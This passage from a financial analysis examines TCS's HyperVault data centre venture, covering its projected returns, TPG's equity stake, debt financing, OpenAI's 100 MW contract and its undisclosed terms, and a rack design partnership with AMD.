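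Nanda's plan to pass on networking at cost also gives up a source of income. Saluja pointed out that connections between customers increase a data centre's revenue and make tenants less likely to leave, and named the American company Equinix as the one that had made the most of this. Nanda promised a highly interconnected design, within TCS's sites and with other networks. But a building with one very large tenant has few customers to connect, so TCS is probably not giving up much income.

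### Testing the promised return

Seksaria expected each phase to have an internal rate of return (IRR) in the "mid to high teens", which he said would be comfortably above the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require. The IRR is the yearly discount rate at which a project's future cash flows are worth what the project costs.

A simple annuity shows how much income such a return requires. Suppose TCS spends Rs 45 crore on one megawatt today and receives the same amount at the end of each year for 15 years, after which the data centre is worth nothing. The yearly amount is:

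Income = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−15)

Here r is the IRR. With r at 15%, each rupee of yearly income is worth 5.85 rupees today, so TCS needs Rs 7.7 crore a year. With r at 18%, it is worth 5.09 rupees, so TCS needs Rs 8.8 crore. TCS needs these amounts after paying for staff, maintenance, insurance and other running costs, so the rent has to be higher. Seksaria didn't say whether his IRR was before or after tax. If it was after tax, the rent has to be higher still.

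Some of the assumptions make the project look better, and others make it look worse. The table shows the yearly income TCS would need per megawatt, in crore rupees, when each assumption is changed on its own.

| Assumption | For a 15% IRR | For an 18% IRR |
|---|---|---|
| Rs 45 crore per MW, 15 years of income | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| The same, with spending spread over an 18-month build | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| The same as the first row, with 25 years of income | 7.0 | 8.2 |
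| Rs 59 crore per MW ($1 billion for 150 MW), 15 years of income | 10.1 | 11.6 |

Ten more years of income make little difference, because money that arrives that late is worth little today at these rates. The unexplained gap between the two prices matters much more. If the higher price is the true cost, TCS needs almost a third more income for the same return.

Landlords often quote data centre rent per kilowatt per month. In that unit, the first row is about Rs 6,400 for a 15% IRR and Rs 7,400 for 18%, and the last row is about Rs 8,400 and Rs 9,700. Rents for ordinary Indian colocation would be an imperfect guide to whether TCS can charge this much, because buildings with air cooling and 10 kW racks cost less to build. The rent in a signed lease, together with any yearly increase, would be a better guide. Saluja asked whether the contracts would include such increases, and Seksaria said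 only that TCS was still in early negotiations.

The return also depends on keeping the building full. At Rs 7.7 crore per MW, a fully let phase earns an IRR of 15%. If an anchor customer took 80% of the space and TCS never let the rest, the IRR would fall to just under 11%. If a tenant filled the phase but left after nine years, one of the contract lengths Saluja suggested, and TCS found no replacement, the IRR would be less than 10%. Either result could be below the cost of capital, so the firm-demand rule and the length of the first contract affect the return more than a small margin on power does.

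Delay is expensive too. If the rent starts a year late after TCS has spent the money, TCS needs 15% more income in every later year to earn a 15% return, the same as if the building had cost 15% more. Nanda listed his priorities as safety, quality, execution and cost, in that order. Putting cost last can make sense even when rents are fixed, because a delay can easily lose more money than careful purchasing saves.

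### A good project with a low return on equity

On the investor call, Seksaria repeated that the new business would not match TCS's ROE of 51%. Bardia (2025), in *TCS data centre RoE to lag IT*, reported this as an admission of lower profitability. A low ROE is compatible with an IRR in the mid to high teens, because IRR covers all the money in a project, including loans, over its whole life, while ROE compares one year's profit with the shareholders' money alone.

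An example with assumed financing shows the difference. If one megawatt costs Rs 45 crore and loans at 9% interest cover 70% of that, TCS and its partners put in Rs 13.5 crore. If the megawatt earns Rs 7.7 crore a year, interest takes Rs 2.8 crore of that in the first full year, and depreciation, spread over 25 years, takes Rs 1.8 crore. After tax at 25%, the profit is Rs 2.3 crore, an ROE of 17%. That would be a reasonable return for a landlord, but only a third of what TCS earns on its services. Seksaria would not give the actual split between debt and equity, but said it would be typical of the industry. In December he said TCS's agreement with its investor TPG should raise TCS's own IRR.

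The business would also remain small next to TCS's services. At Rs 7.7 crore to Rs 8.8 crore per MW, a full gigawatt would earn $0.9 billion to $1 billion a year after running costs, or about 3% of TCS's FY26 revenue. Those earnings would be a larger share of TCS's profit before interest and depreciation, but TCS would have to split them with its partners.

Management hoped to earn more from the services it could sell to the same customers, and the project's IRR presumably leaves out that income. According to TCS's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Krithivasan said in July 2026 that HyperVault's partnerships had brought TCS two very large services deals in the previous quarter. This was the first concrete sign that owning data centres might help the main business. He did not name the customers or give the value of the deals, and TCS might have won some of that work anyway.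 But if the deals were as large as he suggested, they could have added to TCS's income well before HyperVault collected much rent.

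## TPG's investment and the shareholders' objection

TCS found an investor for HyperVault six weeks after announcing the data centre plan. On 20 November 2025 it signed an agreement with TPG, an American investment firm that managed $286 billion. The two would invest up to Rs 18,000 crore (about $2 billion) over several years, with up to Rs 9,180 crore from TCS and up to Rs 8,820 crore from TPG. All of it is equity, so both companies receive shares and cannot demand their money back as a lender could.

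In its press release, TCS (2025) said that a partner would reduce its outlay and help it earn stronger returns for its shareholders. TCS did not need TPG's cash. Its *Earnings Conference Call* (2026) of 12 January put its invested funds at $7.1 billion at the end of December 2025, about seven times its share of the commitment. TPG was useful to TCS mainly because it would bear almost half the risk.

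TPG is investing through both its climate investment business, TPG Rise Climate, and its Asian real estate business. Jim Coulter, TPG's executive chairman, said data centres combine green energy infrastructure, technology and real estate. A climate investor presumably cares about the green energy, which gives HyperVault a reason besides cost to buy renewable power. TPG had already worked with two Tata Group companies, Tata Motors and Tata Technologies, according to Shinde's *TPG to pump $1 billion into TCS data centre business HyperVault*.

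### Who controls HyperVault

TCS set out the main terms in its *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2025), a filing to India's stock exchanges. TCS appoints the majority of HyperVault's directors. TPG can appoint up to two, and loses that right if its holding falls below certain thresholds. TPG also has minority protections, which TCS did not list. Such protections usually include a veto over some major decisions.

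TCS agreed to run its Indian data centre business only through HyperVault, with some exceptions. This stops it from keeping the best projects for itself. Neither TCS nor TPG may sell its HyperVault shares for three years, except to its own affiliates. If the three years run from TPG's first payment, in March 2026, TPG could sell from March 2029, one or two years after Seksaria expected the first rent. TPG also has exit rights, but TCS has not disclosed whether these could require TCS to buy TPG's stake.

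TCS had founded HyperVault on 29 October 2025 with Rs 7.5 crore of capital, according to its *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2025), dated the next day. The TPG deal, which was subject to official approvals and other conditions, closed on 9 March 2026. TPG then paid Rs 199.36 crore for 49% of the company, according to another *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2026). At the same price per share, TCS's 51% would have cost Rs 207.5 crore, which equals the first Rs 7.5 crore plus a further Rs 200 crore. TPG therefore seems to have paid the same price as TCS. All of TPG's money went to HyperVault, and TCS sold none of its own shares.

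On the TCS investor call of 31 October, Saluja asked whether TCS might get a better valuation by waiting two or three years, until the first buildings were running. TCS gave up that chance on the shares it issued in March. In return, TPG invested when HyperVault had no buildings or rental income.

By then, the two partners had paid about Rs 407 crore, or 2% of the commitment. At Nanda's estimate of Rs 45 crore per MW, this would pay for about 9 MW.

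### A stake of 27.5% to 49%

TPG will supply 49% of the partners' money, but TCS expects it to end up with between 27.5% and 49% of HyperVault. TCS has not explained the range. The most likely reason is that most of TPG's money goes into compulsorily convertible preference shares, which must later turn into ordinary shares. The number of ordinary shares can depend on a formula. For example, TPG might receive fewer if HyperVault does well and more if it does badly.

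The shares that HyperVault issued in March fit this explanation. TPG spent Rs 2.7 crore on ordinary shares, Rs 70.5 crore on class A preference shares and Rs 126.1 crore on class B preference shares. If class A converts one for one, class B converts into almost nothing and TCS's holding stays the same, TPG would own about 26%, close to the bottom of the range. TCS has not published the terms of either class, so this could be a coincidence.

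Other explanations for the 27.5% figure are weaker. If TPG invested less than its maximum, TCS would invest less too, because the partners agreed to contribute in a 51:49 ratio. A third shareholder could dilute them both, but it would need 44% of HyperVault to reduce TPG's stake to 27.5%, leaving TCS with 29% and no majority.

If conversion explains the range, the deal may be good for TCS. If TPG held 27.5% and there were no other shareholder, TCS would receive 72.5% of the profit while contributing 51% of the money. That would also explain Seksaria's remark in December that the deal should raise TCS's own IRR, since a partner that paid the same price for the same shares would not change TCS's return on each rupee.

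### How loans change the return

HyperVault also plans to borrow. In a typical arrangement, shareholders pay part of the construction cost and the company borrows the rest. Once the tenant moves in, the rent pays for running costs first, then loan payments, and shareholders get what remains. The lender limits the loan so that income exceeds the payments by a comfortable margin.

The lease largely determines that limit. The megawatt in the earlier example costs Rs 45 crore and earns Rs 7.7 crore a year. If a lender charges 9%, wants full repayment within the first lease, and requires yearly income to be 1.5 times the loan payments, it would lend Rs 31 crore (68% of the cost) with a nine-year lease but only Rs 23 crore (about half) with a six-year lease. A longer lease therefore also reduces the amount that TCS and TPG have to put in.

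Borrowing raises the shareholders' return when things go well and makes it more sensitive to bad news. The table assumes that a 15-year loan at 9% covers 70% of the cost of the same megawatt. Amounts are in crore rupees a year, before tax.

| | All the space let | 80% of the space let |
|---|---|---|
| Income after running costs | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Loan payments | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Left for shareholders | 3.8 | 2.3 |
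| IRR of the whole project | 15% | 11% |
| IRR on the shareholders' money | 27% | 14% to 15% |

Losing a fifth of the income would reduce the project's return by four percentage points and the shareholders' return by almost 13. If income fell by half, it would not quite cover the loan payments.

Sify Infinit Spaces shows how an Indian data centre company's borrowing grows with its buildings. ICRA's *Sify Infinit Spaces Limited* (2025), a credit rating report from September, covered Rs 3,884 crore of term loans, up from Rs 2,236 crore in the previous rating. ICRA later raised its rating from AA- to AA and the total amount it rated to Rs 5,390 crore, because it expected new capacity to bring in more revenue and cash. (These are the amounts that ICRA rated, and Sify may not have drawn all of them.)

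### Paying for the whole gigawatt

The partners' Rs 18,000 crore covers between a quarter and two-fifths of the cost of 1 GW, depending on the estimate.

| Estimate for 1 GW | Cost (Rs crore) | Share covered by TCS and TPG | Still to find (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's Rs 45 crore per MW | 45,000 | 40% | 27,000 |
| Seksaria's lower figure, $6 billion | 53,000 | 34% | 35,000 |
| Seksaria's upper figure, $7 billion | 62,000 | 29% | 44,000 |
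| Hyderabad campus, September 2026 | 70,000 | 26% | 52,000 |

Reuters' *India's TCS beats quarterly revenue estimates, sees better growth in H2* (2025) reports that the brokerage Jefferies put the cost at about $5 billion, which is close to Nanda's figure. The Hyderabad figure is an upper limit. The Pioneer reported that "HyperVault and its partners" would spend it to build and manage the campus, so it may include items that the earlier estimates left out, as well as money from companies other than TPG.

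At Krithivasan's original rate of $1 billion per 150 MW, the partners' commitment would cover 30% of the cost of a gigawatt. This suggests that TCS planned to borrow the other 70% or so, though Seksaria never confirmed a ratio. That money could also come from new shareholders or from rent on the early phases. Seksaria said in October that TCS might have a different combination of partners in each phase.

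He also said that TCS was in advanced discussions with several banks about the debt. TCS did not name a lender or give a loan amount in its November or March filing. If HyperVault borrowed all the funding that Seksaria's estimates leave uncovered, it would need nine to eleven times the term loans that ICRA rated for Sify in September 2025. Banks are more likely to lend for one phase at a time, once that phase has a tenant.

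### Analysts' first reactions

Some analysts liked the plan from the start. On TCS's earnings call of 9 October 2025, Yogesh Aggarwal of HSBC called the heavier investment in AI a very welcome change, then asked what it would cost. Jefferies expected 1 GW to put TCS among India's five largest data centre operators, though that ranking depends on how much competitors build, and several had plans at least as large. According to Upstox's *TCS Q2 Review* (2025), analysts thought TCS had reassured investors that it was keeping up in the global AI race.

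Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley kept their favourable ratings on the shares. Finology Ticker's *TCS Q2 FY26 Results Analysis* (2025) attributed the ratings to TCS's resilient execution as well as its AI strategy, so they are weak evidence of what the banks thought of the data centres. Morgan Stanley's analyst, Gaurav Rateria, had asked on the earnings call whether investors should now expect a very different level of returns from TCS.

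Nomura was more critical, worrying that the data centres could take years to pay off and might lower TCS's return on equity, according to Finology Ticker. Analysts from Macquarie and Citi raised similar points on the call. Rishi Jhunjhunwala of IIFL asked whether TCS would be at any disadvantage to its rivals without the investment, and suggested that software and solutions might fit the company better. Krithivasan repeated his arguments about hyperscalers and the Tata Group but did not name a disadvantage.

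Nomura was right about the slow payback. In the example above, a megawatt of capacity takes 18 months to build and then almost six years at full income to earn back its cost.

The effect on ROE is a weaker reason to object. TCS earns about 51% on its shareholders' funds, so even a project that earned 40% would lower the average. If shareholders could earn 12% elsewhere at a similar risk, a data centre that earns 17% makes them better off despite the lower ROE. But anyone who wants to own data centres can buy shares in a data centre company. People who hold TCS for its dividends didn't ask for a data centre business, so TCS needs to show that it can do something with data centres that a specialist can't.

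### Seksaria's reply, in numbers

Seksaria expected TCS's overall ROE to stay among the best in its industry, because TCS would build in phases and share the cost with lenders and partners. He also said TCS would keep its payouts in their usual range.

The amounts support him on the first two points. TCS made a net profit of Rs 13,884 crore in July to September 2026, according to Business Standard's *TCS Q2 results* (2026). Its full commitment of Rs 9,180 crore is two-thirds of that quarter's profit. Over five to seven years, that is Rs 1,300 crore to Rs 1,800 crore a year, or about 3% of yearly profit at the same rate. A 100 MW phase would need about Rs 900 crore from TCS if loans covered 70% of the cost.

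Investors hardly reacted to the deal. Upstox reported that TCS's shares rose by at most 0.8% in early trading the next day and were soon almost back where they started. The whole commitment was less than 1% of TCS's market value, so even writing it off would explain very little of the fall in the share price in 2026.

TCS has kept its promise on payouts so far. In January 2026 Seksaria said the policy was unchanged. The special dividend for FY26 alone cost about Rs 16,600 crore, nearly twice what TCS had promised HyperVault over several years. In October 2026 the board declared an interim dividend of Rs 12, according to IANS, up from Rs 11 a year earlier. The promise has been easy to keep because HyperVault had taken only about Rs 200 crore from TCS by March, but it will be harder to keep if HyperVault has several phases under construction at once.

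The effect on ROE depends on how TCS funds the investment. The next table starts from TCS's FY25 ROE of 51%. It assumes that TCS invests its whole share (about $1.03 billion) at once, that HyperVault eventually earns an ROE of 17%, and that TCS's deposits earn 7% before tax.

| Source of the money | TCS's ROE during construction | TCS's ROE once HyperVault earns 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Cash that TCS already holds | 50% | 52% |
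| Profits that TCS would otherwise pay out | 46% | 48% |

If TCS uses spare cash, it gives up only the modest interest on its deposits, and its ROE could eventually rise slightly. If it holds back dividends, shareholders' funds grow and ROE falls by up to four or five percentage points, though phasing the investment would make the fall more gradual. TCS would still have a very high ROE in either case.

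### The debt in TCS's accounts

The critics have a better case on the loans, which ROE leaves out. A company normally has to consolidate a subsidiary it controls, adding all of the subsidiary's assets and debts to its own accounts. TCS controls HyperVault's board, so its accounts would probably include all of HyperVault's borrowing, even if TCS owned only 51% of the shares. If loans covered 70% of the cost, a full gigawatt would add about $4.7 billion of debt to TCS's balance sheet, which had no borrowings in March 2026.

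This would show clearly in return on capital employed (ROCE), which is operating profit divided by shareholders' funds plus debt. TCS's services business earns about $7 billion a year on a little over $11 billion of capital, an ROCE of roughly 60%. A finished gigawatt would add as much as $6.7 billion of capital and, at an IRR of 15%, about $0.9 billion a year of operating profit after depreciation. TCS's ROCE would then be about 45% if its services profit didn't change. Saluja had asked about both ratios on the October investor call. Seksaria said he did not expect a major drag on either, which looks fair for ROE but too optimistic for ROCE if TCS builds the whole gigawatt.

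Consolidating the debt would not by itself make TCS responsible for repaying it. If HyperVault borrows on its own, without a guarantee from TCS, lenders can claim its buildings and leases but not TCS's cash, and TCS can lose only what it has invested. TCS did not mention a guarantee in its filings on the TPG deal, though banks may well ask for one before they lend to a company that has not yet finished a building. TCS could afford to give one. At 9%, interest on $4.7 billion would be about $420 million a year, or 6% of TCS's operating profit.

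## OpenAI becomes the first customer, February 2026

OpenAI became HyperVault's first tenant in February 2026, three months after TPG agreed to invest. It agreed to take 100 MW, a tenth of TCS's target, and both companies said this could grow to 1 GW. HyperVault now had a customer to build for and could cite OpenAI when dealing with its banks. But the companies kept most of the contract private, and they announced it together with several software deals in which TCS is OpenAI's customer.

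### How OpenAI came to TCS

OpenAI started by offering to store Indian customers' data in India. This option, called data residency, became available on 7 May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Asia* (2025). It covered ChatGPT Enterprise, for large organisations; ChatGPT Edu, for universities; and the API, which lets programmers use OpenAI's models in their own software. OpenAI made the same offer to customers in Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

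The offer applied to data "at rest", such as saved conversations and files. OpenAI could still run inference, the computation that produces answers, abroad, so an Indian bank's saved chats could stay in India while a data centre in another country answered its questions. In January 2026 OpenAI let some customers keep inference in the United States or Europe, according to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), but it had no such option for India. To provide one, it needed AI chips in an Indian data centre.

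TCS was one of several data centre providers OpenAI could have chosen. OpenAI held early talks with four Indian data centre companies (Yotta, CtrlS, Sify and E2E Networks) and spoke separately to Reliance about a site in Jamnagar, according to Outlook Business' *Stargate Project May Land in India as OpenAI Holds Talks*. HyperVault did not have a building, while some of these other companies had run data centres for years.

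The first reports of talks between OpenAI and TCS came in early December 2025, and they disagreed about how far the talks had got. Business Standard's *TCS eyes tieups with Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, Google for data-centre biz* described them as early-stage, with OpenAI as a possible anchor customer. Outlook Business' *OpenAI in Advanced Talks with TCS to Bring “Stargate” Compute to India*, citing the Economic Times, reported that OpenAI was negotiating for at least 500 MW to train and run models. Senior TCS executives were reportedly in the United States to settle the terms, and an announcement could come by the end of the year. OpenAI signed up in February 2026 for a fifth of that capacity.

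Nobody has explained the difference. The 500 MW may have included later phases, or one side may have become more cautious. Outlook Business also reported that Tata executives wanted to avoid depending too heavily on one customer, and 500 MW would have been half of the planned gigawatt. Since neither company confirmed the larger figure, it is weak evidence that OpenAI scaled back its plans.

TCS was also talking to Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division AWS and the chipmaker Nvidia, mainly about jointly developing products for business customers rather than renting space. Business Standard's sources said TCS was close to signing with Microsoft and Google and expected the various deals to close within about three months. By April TCS had announced a partnership with Google Cloud, but OpenAI was the only tenant it had named. In that month's *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference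 Call* (2026), Subramanian, the chief operating officer, said talks with hyperscalers and AI companies had moved on to site checks and commercial terms. TCS did not name a second tenant on its July call either.

### One deal, two descriptions

The companies announced the agreement on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi. (OpenAI's statement is dated 18 February, presumably because of the time difference.) The agreement was the largest part of the OpenAI for India programme, which also included training certificates, more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences and new offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru. OpenAI (2026) put its weekly users in India at more than 100 million. Only the United States had more ChatGPT users, according to Kanchwala (2025).

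OpenAI and the Tata Group (2026) published separate statements, which differ in several places.

| | OpenAI | Tata Group |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Expansion | "Potential to scale to 1 gigawatt over time" | "An option to scale to 1 GW" |
| Length | Not given | "Multi-year" |
| Part of Stargate | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Staff who get ChatGPT Enterprise | Hundreds of thousands at TCS to begin with, then others in the group | Several thousand across the group |

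The difference between "potential" and "option" could matter a great deal. An option is a contractual right to buy or rent something later, without an obligation to do so. If OpenAI held an option on the other 900 MW at a fixed rent, TCS would have to keep that capacity available while OpenAI decided whether it needed it. TCS would then have promised its whole original target to one company that had committed to a tenth of it. "Potential" suggests only that the two companies may sign more deals.

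TCS does not seem to have reserved the whole gigawatt for OpenAI. In April Subramanian spoke of an "opportunity" to grow to 1 GW and said TCS was having similar conversations with other AI companies and hyperscalers. TCS could serve them all only if OpenAI took less than 1 GW or TCS built more than planned.

The first 100 MW is 1% of Stargate's 10 GW target, and a full gigawatt would be 10%. Stargate covers both training and inference, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Becomes First Customer of TCS Data Centre Business*, so the Indian site could be used for either. OpenAI's stated reasons for the project all concern running finished models for Indian users, which suggests the site is for inference. That fits Sathe's forecast that AI companies would use India for inference by default.

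### What the companies did not disclose

Neither statement contains the basic terms of a lease, or even the word "lease".

| Missing term | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Length in years | Banks lend less against a shorter lease |
| Rent and yearly increases | HyperVault's return depends mainly on these |
| Site | The cost of land and power varies by city, as does the wait for a grid connection |
| Start date | A late start lowers HyperVault's return |
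| Penalty for leaving | Without one, HyperVault could lose its only named tenant and keep the debt |
| Buyer of the chips | The chips cost several times as much as the building |

In its April results release, TCS repeated the February terms almost word for word, and it gave no new details of the contract on its July call. HyperVault announced a site in Hyderabad in September. The Pioneer's report describes the site as a campus for AI companies and hyperscalers in general and does not name OpenAI as a tenant.

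Subramanian told analysts in April that there was "a committed capacity of 100 MW". She probably meant that OpenAI had committed to renting that capacity, since she was explaining how AI companies could become TCS's customers. Her words could also mean that TCS had committed to providing it.

Saluja had pointed out that big cloud companies in India don't sign a firm contract until the operator has its approvals, so a deal with no named site could be a preliminary agreement, with a binding lease to follow. Subramanian's word "committed" and Krithivasan's remark on the same call that HyperVault had won "customer commitments" suggest something firmer. But OpenAI may be able to withdraw if TCS fails to find a suitable site or misses a deadline, as tenants of unfinished buildings often can.

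The penalty for leaving early is perhaps the most important undisclosed term. Under the cost and income assumed earlier, if OpenAI left after six years and TCS found no other tenant, TCS would barely recover what it had spent, and its IRR would be less than 1%. To still earn the promised 15%, TCS would need a leaving fee of about Rs 37 crore per MW, or Rs 3,700 crore for the full 100 MW. The actual fee would probably be much lower, because TCS could look for another tenant. Even so, a contract that let OpenAI leave early without a fee would be worth far less than one that bound it for fifteen years, and outsiders can't tell which TCS has signed.

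HyperVault is very unlikely to buy the chips. At Stargate's average of $50 billion per gigawatt, a 100 MW data centre with its computers costs about $5 billion. By TCS's estimates, the building accounts for roughly $500 million to $670 million of this. That leaves more than $4 billion, over twice what TCS and TPG together have promised for the whole of HyperVault. OpenAI could buy the chips itself, or another company could buy them and rent them to OpenAI.

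The Tata Group's statement refers to "AI infrastructure", which could include chips. OpenAI wrote of "data center capacity", which fits TCS's passive model better. TCS signed an agreement with the chipmaker AMD in the same quarter, but in April Subramanian listed it separately from the OpenAI deal and did not say AMD's machines were for OpenAI.

### How much 100 MW brings in

HyperVault needs to earn about Rs 770 crore to Rs 880 crore ($87 million to $99 million) a year from 100 MW to reach an IRR of 15% to 18%, based on the earlier annuity calculation. The rent OpenAI agreed to could be higher or lower than this estimate. If the building costs $1 billion per 150 MW, as Krithivasan first said, HyperVault needs about Rs 1,010 crore to Rs 1,160 crore a year.

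TCS's revenue was Rs 73,188 crore for July to September 2026, according to Business Today's *TCS Q2 FY27 results* (2026), and Rs 72,275 crore in the previous quarter. At that rate, annual revenue would be about Rs 291,000 crore. The income from OpenAI would be around 0.3% of this, or 0.4% at the higher building cost.

HyperVault's reported revenue could be much larger than its income from rent. If it buys the electricity and bills OpenAI for it, the bill may count as revenue even if TCS makes no profit on it. At full load and the Rs 7 per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier, the electricity would cost about Rs 770 crore to Rs 800 crore a year, roughly as much as the rent brings in. HyperVault's revenue would then be at least 0.5% to 0.6% of TCS's total, and about half of it would go to the power suppliers.

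The effect on profit is smaller still. At the Rs 2.3 crore per MW in the earlier financing example, OpenAI's 100 MW would make a profit of Rs 230 crore in its first full year. TCS would get Rs 117 crore to Rs 167 crore of that, depending on whether its final share is 51% or 72.5%. This would be about one day's profit for TCS as a whole, which earned about Rs 150 crore a day in the September 2026 quarter.

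TCS would need nine more contracts of this size to fill the whole gigawatt, or fewer if OpenAI takes more capacity. Subramanian said in April that demand was settling at 100 to 200 MW per customer, so OpenAI's first contract is at the bottom of that range.

### What each side gained

OpenAI gave three reasons for wanting capacity in India: lower latency, data residency, and work for governments and other customers with strict security rules. Lower latency, meaning a shorter delay before a response begins, is probably the weakest reason for ordinary chat. The eastern United States is about 13,000 km from Mumbai, so a signal in optical fibre needs at least 0.13 seconds to get there and back. A user who waits several seconds for a long answer will hardly notice the extra delay. It matters more in a voice conversation, or when an AI agent makes hundreds of short requests one after another.

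Data residency is a stronger reason. OpenAI already stored some Indian customers' data in the country, and with chips there it could also promise them that the data would be processed there. Some government departments and regulated companies might not buy the service otherwise. OpenAI did not estimate how much business it expected to win from such customers. If most of the capacity went to ordinary Indian users instead, it would still be useful, but OpenAI would have less reason to pay extra for an Indian site.

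TCS got the firm demand it had said it would wait for before building. A 100 MW contract would fill the smallest phase Seksaria had described. It would fill only half of a 200 MW phase, and the rent would not quite cover the loan payments in the earlier example until TCS found another tenant. If TCS built a larger phase around OpenAI, it would therefore again rely on customers it had not yet signed.

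The contract should also make it easier for HyperVault to borrow. In October 2025 Seksaria could tell banks only that customers were interested. After OpenAI signed, he could show them a tenant, a capacity and, presumably, a rent, although a bank would also want to know whether OpenAI could pay for the whole term. The deal helped less with equity funding, because TPG had signed its agreement in November, before HyperVault had a tenant.

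The deal may also help HyperVault attract other customers, since a large AI company is more likely to consider a new landlord once another has checked its plans. This effect is hard to measure, and no second customer had been named by July.

### Buying from a tenant

TCS presented the lease as part of a wider partnership. OpenAI said the Tata Group planned to give ChatGPT Enterprise to its employees over several years, and that TCS intended to standardise its software teams on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The two companies will also develop AI agents for particular industries and jointly sell OpenAI's products. According to DataCentreNews UK, TCS will install these products and connect them to clients' existing systems in several regions.

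In April, Subramanian said TCS wanted "360-degree partnerships" with AI companies, in which it uses their products, develops industry products with them, sells with them and rents data centre space to them. She called the last part a unique opportunity because it allowed TCS's suppliers to become its customers.

If TCS pays OpenAI for software and OpenAI pays HyperVault rent, part of the rent is in effect TCS's own money. Such a lease is weaker evidence that AI companies need data centre space in India, because OpenAI might have signed it partly to get a very large software customer.

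How serious this is depends on how many licences TCS buys. Neither company gave a price, but at about $24 to $27 a month each, licences for 300,000 users would cost TCS as much as HyperVault earns from OpenAI. At the same price, licences for 5,000 users would cost less than 2% of that income. OpenAI's "hundreds of thousands" is closer to the first case and the Tata Group's "several thousand" to the second. The smaller number may be only the first batch, though OpenAI said the plan would start with hundreds of thousands.

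Even in the first case, there is good reason to think OpenAI wants the capacity for its own sake. Whoever equips the building has to spend more than $4 billion on computers, and nobody would do that to win software sales of perhaps $90 million a year. This reason becomes much stronger once the chips are ordered, because until then OpenAI can announce a partnership without spending much.

TCS also buys AI software from companies that rent no data centre space from it. In July Krithivasan announced a partnership with OpenAI's rival Anthropic that included 50,000 licences, and he mentioned no data centre contract. OpenAI also named HCLTech, which was not renting it data centre space, among its recent Indian partners. IT companies need these tools for their main business, so TCS would probably have bought some of OpenAI's software anyway. But Subramanian's "similar conversations" suggest that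 TCS hoped Anthropic and others would become tenants too, so the Anthropic licences may not be entirely separate from HyperVault.

TCS would also gain little by overpaying OpenAI for licences in return for a higher rent. It would bear the full cost of the licences but share HyperVault's profit with TPG, so at a 51% stake it would get back only about half of every extra rupee OpenAI paid in rent, before tax. DataCentreNews UK describes the infrastructure contract as separate from the rest of the partnership, which is some further protection against such a trade, though the same executives could still have negotiated both together.

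The services side of the partnership may end up being worth more to TCS than the rent. TCS's AI services revenue rose from an annual rate of $2.3 billion in March 2026 to $2.6 billion in June. That increase of roughly $300 million is about three times the yearly income TCS needs from OpenAI's 100 MW. TCS has not said how much of the growth came from selling OpenAI's products, and it would have earned some of it without a data centre. Services also have a lower margin before interest and depreciation than rent does, so the two kinds of income are not directly comparable.

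TCS called its investment in HyperVault a "catalyst" for its partnerships with OpenAI, AMD and the equipment maker ABB. This is plausible for OpenAI, since few other IT services companies could offer it both a building and a route to large corporate clients. But Seksaria said in April that spending on partners such as OpenAI, AMD and ServiceNow, together with more sales events, had reduced the operating margin by half a percentage point in the March quarter. That is about Rs 350 crore in three months, or 40% to 46% of the estimated annual income from the lease. OpenAI accounted for only part of the spending, and TCS hopes to recover the money through new services contracts.

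### The share price

TCS's shares rose only briefly after the announcement. They gained as much as 1.98% to reach Rs 2,748 in early trading on 19 February, according to Business Today (2026), but later in the session fell to Rs 2,679.10, 0.6% below the previous day's close. The Sensex, an index of 30 large Indian companies, closed 1.48% lower that day, according to DIPAM's *Market Monitor* (2026), a daily note from the government department that manages the state's shareholdings. TCS may therefore have done slightly better than the market, but its price of Rs 2,679.10 was recorded during the session, while the index figure is from the close.

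The early rise briefly added about Rs 19,000 crore to TCS's market value, more than four times the estimated Rs 4,500 crore cost of a 100 MW building. A 100 MW lease couldn't justify such a gain, so the buyers were either expecting a lot from the rest of the partnership or making the kind of small bets that move share prices every day. TCS's shares had lost 17% since the start of 2026 and had reached their lowest price in a year six days earlier, and a contract worth 0.3% of revenue was too small to reverse that decline.

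## Chips, land and power: from the contract to the Hyderabad site

When TCS and OpenAI announced their contract in February 2026, they did not say where the 100 MW of capacity would be or whose chips it would use. By September TCS had a design partnership with a chipmaker and land for far more than 100 MW, including a site near Hyderabad that could hold the whole gigawatt. TCS had still not said which site OpenAI would use.

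### AMD's Helios racks

On 16 February 2026, three days before the OpenAI announcement, TCS agreed through HyperVault to develop an AI infrastructure design with the American chipmaker AMD. The design is based on Helios, AMD's rack-scale system.

The basic unit of an ordinary data centre is the server, and a customer puts as many in a cabinet as will fit. In a rack-scale system, the supplier designs the whole cabinet as one computer. The largest AI models don't fit in the memory of a single chip, so engineers split them across many chips, which must constantly exchange results. Inside one cabinet, the links between chips can be short and very fast, and software can treat the chips almost as a single large one.

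Helios combines AMD's MI455X graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the calculation, with AMD's "Venice" central processors and "Vulcano" network cards. Programmers program the GPUs with ROCm, AMD's open software. Developers wrote much of today's AI software for chips from AMD's larger rival Nvidia, so a customer that chooses Helios may have to adapt its programs.

TCS and AMD also promised a blueprint for an AI data centre of up to 200 MW, the size of the largest phase in TCS's plan. That figure applies only to the design. AMD did not promise to supply 200 MW of chips, and TCS did not say it had ordered any.

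### Who would own the racks

The announcement doesn't name a buyer for the equipment, but the cost makes TCS an unlikely one. At Stargate's average cost, the computers for 200 MW would come to almost $9 billion, which is more than TCS's invested funds and over four times what TCS and TPG had promised HyperVault. TCS and AMD said they would work with hyperscalers and AI companies to speed up data centre construction in India, and those companies are the most likely owners of the racks.

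The agreement therefore involves TCS in designing the active layer, but probably not in owning it. TCS can still gain from the design work, because a building for 240 kW racks has to match them in floor strength, voltage, pipework and coolant temperature, and mistakes are expensive to correct once the concrete has set. TCS could also charge for installing and running the racks.

A design that fits one supplier's racks too closely could put off other tenants, though. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and many AI companies use Nvidia's. HyperVault can't know which racks a tenant will want for its second or third generation of machines, so it would be safer to use the AMD design as one option among several.

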